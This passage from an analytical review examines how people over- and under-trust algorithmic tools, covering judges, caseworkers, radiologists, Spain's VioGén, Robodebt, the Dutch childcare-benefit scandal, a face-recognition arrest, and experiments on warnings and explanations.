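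For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Almost all the judges ignored it. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. The state sentencing commission's figures showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Some of the others declined because they knew nothing about the tool, so those who took part probably knew more about it than most.

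Pruss traces the result to three features of the organisation around the tool. One was local habit. Some judges already ordered background reports in every trial case, others only in serious cases or almost never, and none wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and some defendants would spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

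Another cause was the tool's political history. The commission received more than 100 public statements about it between 2017 and 2019, most of them hostile and many concerned with racial bias. It responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the score. The revised tool showed the same message for the safest and the riskiest defendants, so judges could tell that a defendant was unusual but not whether the risk was unusually high or low.

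Few judges knew how the tool worked. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One judge, who did not believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervisor during the interview. Another spoke to Pruss while supposedly attending an online training course.

About half of the judges worried that risk scores would leave out a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias. But these concerns tended to come up later in the interviews, when Pruss asked about them. A slim majority supported using risk scores somewhere in the justice system, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Even a self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools preferred the more detailed one that local probation officers already used. Fear of losing discretion doesn't explain much either,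 because most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion.

The order in which people mention their reasons is weak evidence of what drove them. Some judges didn't know the recommendation existed, which is stronger evidence because they can't have been rejecting it out of distrust. Judges who ignored a box containing almost no information were hardly trusting it too little. Pruss also uses the findings to argue for abolishing risk scores in criminal justice, but they are a better argument against this tool, which no longer showed judges a score by the time it reached them.

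### Caseworkers' reactions to a score

People can misremember their reasons in an interview. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues instead transcribed recordings of 41 child-protection meetings held during the trial in Douglas County, Colorado (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). The teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, for about 12 minutes each. For a random subset, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Staff were told to look at the score only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

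When the score matched the team's view, the team noted the match and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

Staff found middling scores useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team, unsure about a complex case, took an 8 to mean that the tool's prediction was uncertain too, because the score fell near the middle of the scale. Yet children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. The 8 was therefore fairly reassuring, though it shouldn't have settled the matter, because a report may need investigation even when the chance of removal is low. The screen also displayed the removal rate for each score, but the teams talked only about the score.

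When the score contradicted their judgment, staff usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team dropped a case with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old problems behind the score. In another case, a mother had injured her child during a fight, and a caseworker said the score would have been 1 without the family's past record.

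Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but many of the objections were sound. The tool didn't use the new allegation, so its score couldn't reflect the child's injury. Other objections were guesses. For example, staff assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but the model didn't use them. Some staff admitted they hadn't read the training material.

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both towards more scrutiny. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, a team had dropped an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, and the team alerted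 the colleagues handling the open case. Counting these two changes against all 207 reports would understate the score's influence, because the teams saw scores for only some of the reports.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but the transcripts are better evidence that scores rarely changed minds. Teams discussed each case before opening the score, so the recordings should have captured any change of mind. That order may also have made the score less useful. In the other Colorado trial, the score seems to have helped by prompting teams to ask what had changed in a family, which is less likely to happen once they have already discussed the case. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew that researchers were watching.

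In one meeting, staff who had decided to drop a case worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score". Nobody there thought the score was right, but they worried about how disagreeing with it would look to someone else. Doctors share this concern.

### Jurors and the doctor who overruled AI

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, a researcher in the university's radiology department. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Different participants read different accounts of what AI had found on the same scan.

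| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The exact figure for the flagged bleed comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Participants were less harsh on a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they knew the AI's error rate.

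Bernstein suspects that people think AI never fails, which would explain why the error rates helped. But some extra blame is reasonable even without this belief, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had a second chance to find the bleed.

A jury hears about only a few of a radiologist's decisions. Suppose AI flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a bleed. A radiologist acts on nine of those and clears the other 91 scans, missing one bleed. Only the missed bleed reaches court, so the jury sees the one case in which the radiologist was wrong to overrule the AI and none of the 90 in which the radiologist was right. An error rate gives jurors some idea of the cases they don't see.

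A later study by the same team tested whether a second look would protect the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist examined the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist examined it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who looked twice.

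The two versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist had formed an independent view, so the study can't show which difference mattered to jurors. It also doesn't show that a second look catches more bleeds, since the radiologist missed this one both times. If hospitals adopted double readings for legal protection, radiologists would spend more time on each scan with no guarantee of better care.

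German courts don't use juries in malpractice cases and usually rely on independent medical experts, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, presented an invented case to 248 German physicians and to 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople. In the case, a cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

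All three groups thought accepting advice to give the standard dose was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they gave equivalent ratings to accepting and rejecting its advice. The researchers conclude that doctors keep their discretion in such cases.

But in the American ratings, doctors who went against the AI scored 0.42 points lower than doctors who gave the same treatment on its advice. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not, while those who gave the unusual dose scored 5.16 and 4.74. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who followed and rejected its advice probably got equivalent ratings because people's preference for standard care offset their preference for following the AI. The penalty for going against the AI was small, and even the least popular choice had an average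 rating on the favourable side of the scale.

### How fear of blame can lead a doctor to follow bad advice

The same reasoning applies to a radiologist as to a judge who fears defying a bail recommendation. Suppose a needless follow-up scan causes the radiologist 1 unit of trouble and a lost lawsuit causes 50. Assume for simplicity that every missed bleed goes to court and that juries decide as they did in Bernstein's experiment. Without AI, the radiologist loses 56% of the time, so a miss means 28 units of trouble on average, and a follow-up is worth ordering if the chance of a bleed is above 1/(1 + 28), or 3.4%. If the AI has flagged the scan, the radiologist loses 73% of the time, so a miss means 36.5 units and the cut-off falls to 2.7%.

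A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed at 3% after considering the AI's warning will therefore order a follow-up if that warning is on file, but would clear the scan at the same 3% if no warning were on file. The follow-up means worry, further tests and perhaps expense for the patient.

This change in the cut-off is small. The pressure could be much greater if a recorded flag also made patients more likely to sue or hospitals more likely to settle, but mock-jury studies can't measure either effect.

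Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a record of the AI's advice makes radiologists follow it. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results they believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had planted 12 errors in these results, including eight false alarms. They told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

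On the eight X-rays with false alarms, they recommended a needless follow-up 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they expected the results to be deleted and 86.0% when they expected the results to stay on file. The difference between the last two rates was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). They missed cancers that the AI had called normal 26.7% of the time when they expected the results to be deleted and 33.0% when they expected them to stay on file, but this difference could be due to chance.

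Fear of the record therefore accounts for about 5 of the 35 percentage points by which false alarms raised needless follow-ups, and the rest of the effect remained when no record would be kept. The 5 points are uncertain because the researchers analysed only five radiologists, and the difference amounts to two of their 40 readings. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, though, so a record may matter more in a hospital. Blame seems to add to over-trust in radiology but probably doesn't explain most of it.

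Doctors also fear blame for following AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that uncritical reliance could count as negligence, and one worried about having to document whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors discussed a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the doctor's own assessment suggests otherwise. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's NHS has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

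Doctors can avoid both dangers by not consulting the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins researcher, of how liability affects that choice. The model predicts that doctors will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them and avoid it when they are uncertain, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Fear of blame could therefore make doctors consult a tool too little, and defer to it too much once it has given advice. The interviews show that doctors have the worries the model assumes, but not that they behave as it predicts.

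### What doctors say about AI and what they do with it

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026, according to The ASCO Post. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reported that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. More than three-quarters said AI helped them care for patients, and 40% were equally excited and concerned about it.

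These figures are weak evidence of whether doctors follow AI's advice on a diagnosis. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026) reports that the most common uses were summarising medical research and writing clinical notes. A doctor could be enthusiastic about software that saves an hour of typing and still ignore a warning about a drug. Similarly, some Pennsylvania judges praised risk scores in general but ignored the one on their own form.

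Fear of blame can lead people to rely on an AI they don't trust. A radiologist may order a scan because the AI flagged something, even though she thinks the flag is wrong and would give the AI a low rating in a survey.

People may also not know how much a tool influences them. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany who used language models. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Yet three recalled cases in which the AI's answer had nearly swayed them too far. People can report only the cases they noticed, so experiments that plant wrong advice measure over-trust better than interviews do.

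## Official inquiries into failures

An official inquiry can compel people to testify and agencies to hand over their emails, so it can establish who knew a tool was failing and what they did about it. Australia and the Netherlands have held such inquiries into their benefit systems. In Spain, a judicial body reviewed killings of women whose level of danger the police had already scored. In Kentucky, a federal court is considering a case about an arrest that followed a facial-recognition match. Only the Dutch and Kentucky cases involved machine learning.

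| Case | Software | What staff could do with its output |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Fixed formula with weighted answers | Raise the score but not lower it |
| Robodebt, Australia | Simple arithmetic rule | Very little |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Learned model that chose files for review | Review the file without knowing the reason for the score |
| Wrongful arrest, Kentucky | Learned face-matching model | Investigate before making an arrest |

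### Low scores and later killings in Spain

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered 35 questions about the case in VioGén, a risk-assessment system, which rated it "low risk". She went home without protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star, traced the events between her report and her death.

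A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. The police have not released the assessment, so it isn't clear whether the formula underestimated the danger or officers gave it incomplete answers. If the answers were incomplete, the officers made their mistake before they had a score to trust.

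Hemid won a restraining order within days, but her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help. He says the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because the case had a low score.

In an earlier case, in 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her. The judge was supposed to check the police assessment independently, but a judge who relies on the score can repeat its mistake.

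### Why neither Spanish figure proves over-trust

Officials told the newspaper that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces that figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe what officers do now. The figure also doesn't measure whether the accepted scores were right. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* notes that officers could only increase a score, so an officer who thought one was too high still counted as accepting it. Officers also turn the victim's account into yes-or-no answers, so the score may partly reflect what they already thought.

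The newspaper also looked at judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove the tool is broken, because most women get such scores. In 2024, 83% of the women in active cases had been rated as facing little risk. If the scores contained no information, about 83% of the women killed should have had low ones too. On these figures, the killing rate was nearly four times as high among women with higher scores, even though higher scores bring more protection.

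The comparison is rough, because the killings span more than a decade and the 83% is from a single moment. The interior ministry also objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry has refused to release their scores.

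Killings are also too rare to show whether officers should have doubted a particular score. About 0.03% of the women assessed were later killed. Combined with the other figures, that suggests roughly one killing for every 5,000 women with a low or negligible score. Further violence is a more useful test. About 8% of women with negligible scores and 14% of those with low scores reported more harm, so calling a risk "negligible" was dangerously reassuring.

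An investigator could show over-trust only by finding officers who kept a low score despite knowing about a danger the form had missed. Neither the 95% nor the 55 of 98 measures how often that happened. Some officers may have had too little time to find out more, since in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

### What Spain changed in 2025

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025*, which took effect on 30 June 2025, overhauled Spain's system and abolished the lowest risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The instruction acknowledges that the old label implied an absence of risk, although serious attacks sometimes followed. "Low" now means roughly the risk that an average victim of this kind of violence faces, which is less misleading but doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

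Other changes may improve the information that goes into the score. Officers should try to check the victim's account against sources such as witnesses and relatives, and minimize "don't know" answers. They can redo the first assessment for up to 72 hours as they learn more. They must also tell the victim her risk level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to correct a mistake. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed before the overhaul knew their score.

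The software still doesn't use machine learning, and officers can still raise its scores but not lower them. That rule protects women from an officer who wrongly dismisses a warning, but it also stops officers from correcting a score that is too high and freeing up protection for someone else. This matters in places like Seville, where a police commander said about 20 new cases arrive every day.

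### Robodebt and the staff who objected

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its software divided a person's yearly pay, taken from tax records, evenly across the fortnights of the year or job, then compared the result with the income the person had declared. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) points out that this algorithm was comparatively simple, so its harms were predictable from the start.

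Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The rule spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully declared no income. The government then demands that she repay benefits unless she can prove otherwise.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the figures, sometimes for pay they had received five years earlier. By late January 2017, 76% of the people processed by the online system had debts based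 on averaging.

Several people could have stopped Robodebt. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might not comply with the law, which based benefits on what they actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that no new law was needed. A pilot that year produced another warning. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts.

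Frontline staff noticed the problem too. In January 2017 one employee, a Ms Taylor, wrote to the head of her department to tell her she was "being misled", according to The Canberra Times. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the commission that the basis for the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that managers told worried staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended. A whistle-blower said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

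These caseworkers did not over-trust the software. A survey would probably have found plenty of scepticism among them, but there might have been almost no overrides to count because the caseworkers had so little power to correct the results.

The over-trust in Robodebt was institutional. An institution over-trusts a tool when it plans its budget, staffing and appeals as though the tool's output were more reliable than the evidence shows, whatever its employees believe. Robodebt's expected savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, so taking their objections seriously would have undermined the reason for the scheme.

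Some officials concealed what they knew, so over-trust doesn't explain everything. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Someone who knows about a flaw and hides it can cause other people to trust the tool too much. The Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then used his report to defend the system.

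A tribunal that heard appeals overturned debts based on averaging. The department complied in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal's decisions were not published, which made them easier to ignore. In September 2019, when the government was facing court challenges, its Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government abandoned the practice two months later and eventually agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of $1.751 billion.

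The commission's report, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. But adding a person would not have been enough, because a person who has to apply a bad rule will reach the same bad result. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when someone didn't reply. More usefully, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and releasing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

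### A learned model and a harsh rule in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. One mother was billed more than €100,000, and Heikkilä reports that her ordeal lasted nine years.

Part of the system was a learned model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes software that scored benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy and changed how it worked as it learned from experience. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authority used it from April 2013 to July 2020. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes below €20,000. The model also flagged people without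 Dutch nationality more often.

A civil servant had to review each application that the model flagged. But Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that the reviewer got no explanation for the high score, so they couldn't tell whether it reflected a suspicious claim or just a low income. It is unclear how often reviewers cleared flagged families, so the evidence doesn't show whether they trusted the model too much.

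A learning system of this kind can also create evidence that seems to confirm its scores. If officials mostly check poor families, they will find most errors there, and a model trained on those results will keep flagging poor families. Errors among the families they don't check stay hidden, as in the selective labels problem.

The other part was a rule, made by people, under which officials treated minor mistakes, such as sending documents late, as signs of fraud (DutchNews, 2023). Even an accurate model would have done damage under that rule, because the institution misunderstood what the score meant. Suppose a model flags 1,000 applications, of which 400 contain an error and 10 of those 400 are fraudulent. An office that treats every error as fraud will wrongly accuse 390 families, however good the model is at finding errors.

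In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found that the government had acted illegally and that politicians and the press had whipped up alarm about fraud. Replacing the model with human inspectors would have left the government's policy in place.

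### A face match in Kentucky

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after facial-recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued the detective.

The complaint alleges that the detective relied solely on the match and failed to verify Osorio's identity properly, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). It also states that department policy treated a match only as a lead, not as proof of a suspect's identity. If the complaint is right, the detective lacked the further evidence that the policy required. Checking where Osorio had been that day might have prevented the arrest.

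In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

A facial recognition match is weak evidence by itself because the software searches for people who look like the suspect. Suppose police search 10 million photographs, the thief isn't among them, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million. It will return about ten innocent people, all of whom resemble the thief. An officer who agrees that the faces look alike adds little, because the software returned those people for their resemblance. The officer needs a different kind of evidence, such as bank records or an alibi check.

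In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff doubted the output and the institution insisted on it. Osorio's case was the reverse, because the institution in Florence had a suitably cautious written policy that the detective allegedly didn't follow. A warning in a policy does little good if an officer can make an arrest without anyone checking for the missing evidence.

Other American police forces face similar accusations. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges that North Dakota police had no evidence to support the match.

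### What an inquiry can and cannot show

Inquiries are very good at reconstructing a chain of causes, including events that no experiment or override rate could reveal. The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. This evidence allowed it to show that the lawyers' warning existed, that the Cabinet proposal left it out, and that officials later gave the Ombudsman a false explanation.

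An inquiry can't show how common a failure is. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. To calculate an error rate, a researcher would also need to know how many arrests followed a match and how many of the people arrested were innocent but never managed to prove it.

A review of killings also leaves out VioGén's successes. AlgorithmWatch describes a man in Seville whom VioGén had rated as high risk and who wore a tracking wristband. Police saw its signal moving quickly towards the victim's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her. Such a review also cannot show how many women would have died if the police had relied on their own judgment instead of VioGén.

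Hindsight is also a problem. Investigators know which warnings turned out to be right and can trace them through an agency's emails. Those emails may also contain equally worried messages about systems that worked well. The warnings about Robodebt were unusually strong because a simple calculation could show that averaging gave wrong results. Most warnings about a risk score are harder to judge at the time.

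### Why ignored warnings rarely lead to an inquiry

People are also harmed when staff ignore a tool that is right, but this seldom causes a public scandal, partly because the blame falls on an individual. If a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient dies, the family may sue the doctor. The mock jurors described earlier were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled AI. A malpractice case can establish whether one doctor was careless, but it gives nobody much reason to ask how often other doctors ignore the same warnings.

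The harm from ignoring correct warnings is also scattered. Robodebt applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, who could recognise their own experience in news reports and join a class action. If 1,000 doctors each ignored one correct warning a year, 1,000 patients would be mistreated, each by a different doctor with a different excuse. Many of the patients would never learn that there had been a warning.

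Sometimes even the person who caused the harm cannot see it, as when a judge needlessly detains someone against a tool's advice. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, only a statistical comparison across many judges revealed that most of them were making outcomes worse by overriding the tool.

Lessons drawn only from inquiries will lean towards distrust. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) reported on a fairly simple model that helped the Dutch tax authority choose which VAT refund claims to check. The share of returns in which the authority detected errors rose from 17% to 34%. The audit doesn't show whether the authority treated taxpayers fairly. But if inspectors had ignored the model, they would probably have kept finding about half as many errors, and nobody would have held an inquiry.

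## Tests of designs meant to correct trust

A design meant to correct trust can reduce excessive trust but increase insufficient trust, or the reverse. Many tests of warnings, explanations and training report only an overall score, which can hide this tradeoff.

### Warning signals

After finding that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice, Qazi's team tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

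The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light worked. The language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 (the model ChatGPT was running on) rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if the average was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT is right 90% of the time and the three ratings are 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is 85% and the physician sees a red light.

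Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score pools the cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made physicians reject good recommendations. The increase could come from a gain of about 15 points on the three cases with wrong advice and no change on the others, or from a gain of 25 points on those three cases and a loss of 10 on the cases with right advice. In practice, with a tool that is wrong in one case in ten, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 6.5.

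The planted errors probably also made the light seem more effective than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 had not made those mistakes itself, so it had a fair chance of detecting them. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might share some of them. Still, the light is more promising than a general warning because it shows the physician which recommendations to doubt.

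General warnings can help when people can check the advice themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked volunteers to classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. Before the first experiment, some of the 175 volunteers read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

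The "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors on the samples that the AI got wrong, and the uninformed group made the most, though the gap between them was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The groups did about equally well on the samples that the AI got right. The warning therefore reduced errors from too much trust without a visible rise in errors from too little. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly.

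The uninformed volunteers gave the best estimate of how often the AI failed (22%, against a true rate of 17%), yet they followed its mistakes most. Knowing a tool's error rate therefore doesn't ensure that people act on it. In a later experiment, volunteers who had read a general warning still made more errors than volunteers who had no AI. The task was easy, and anyone who looked closely could see the right answer, but a judge can't check a risk score that way.

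### Stated uncertainty

A tool could also report how uncertain its output is, so that staff rely on it less in doubtful cases. The traffic light is a simple version of this. A large field experiment in college admissions is indirectly relevant, because it measured what happens when staff see a score without being told how uncertain it is.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university in its 2022 admissions round. They built two models of similar accuracy, using slightly different past data, and the models gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, from one of the two models chosen at random. If the officers had relied heavily on the scores, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores would have had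 a clear advantage.

The university admitted about 4.4% of those applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the gap (*p* = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. That is a little strong, because their margin of error includes an advantage of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

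Even so, the officers were clearly not just following the scores, so a display of uncertainty would have had little over-trust to correct. Such a display might still help people who do follow a tool closely. The result also doesn't show that the officers trusted the scores too little. The models predicted admission from the university's past decisions and had no access to recommendation letters, so an officer who had read the whole file had good reason to give the score little weight.

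### Explanations

An explanation can help people catch wrong advice if checking the reasoning is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people accept more wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people performed with AI.

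Language models can explain their answers at length, which might affect when people trust them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected.

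| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad.

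The table gives little support to that account. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. They also accepted right diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning was flawed and 91% when it was sound, which is hard to explain if they were checking each step. Some of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step group had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, although this comparison leaves out the cases in which the format could matter most. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

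If the advantage is real, it seems to come from people using more of the correct advice, so this format would help correct under-trust. The ranked list looks worse, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest this is because five named options feel like a complete set, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. But GPT-4 was wrong on only seven cases with the ranked list and on four or five with the other formats, and the cases it got wrong weren't all the same across formats. One or two tempting wrong answers could explain much of the gap.

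### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that reduced over-reliance most also tended to strike people as frustrating or cumbersome.

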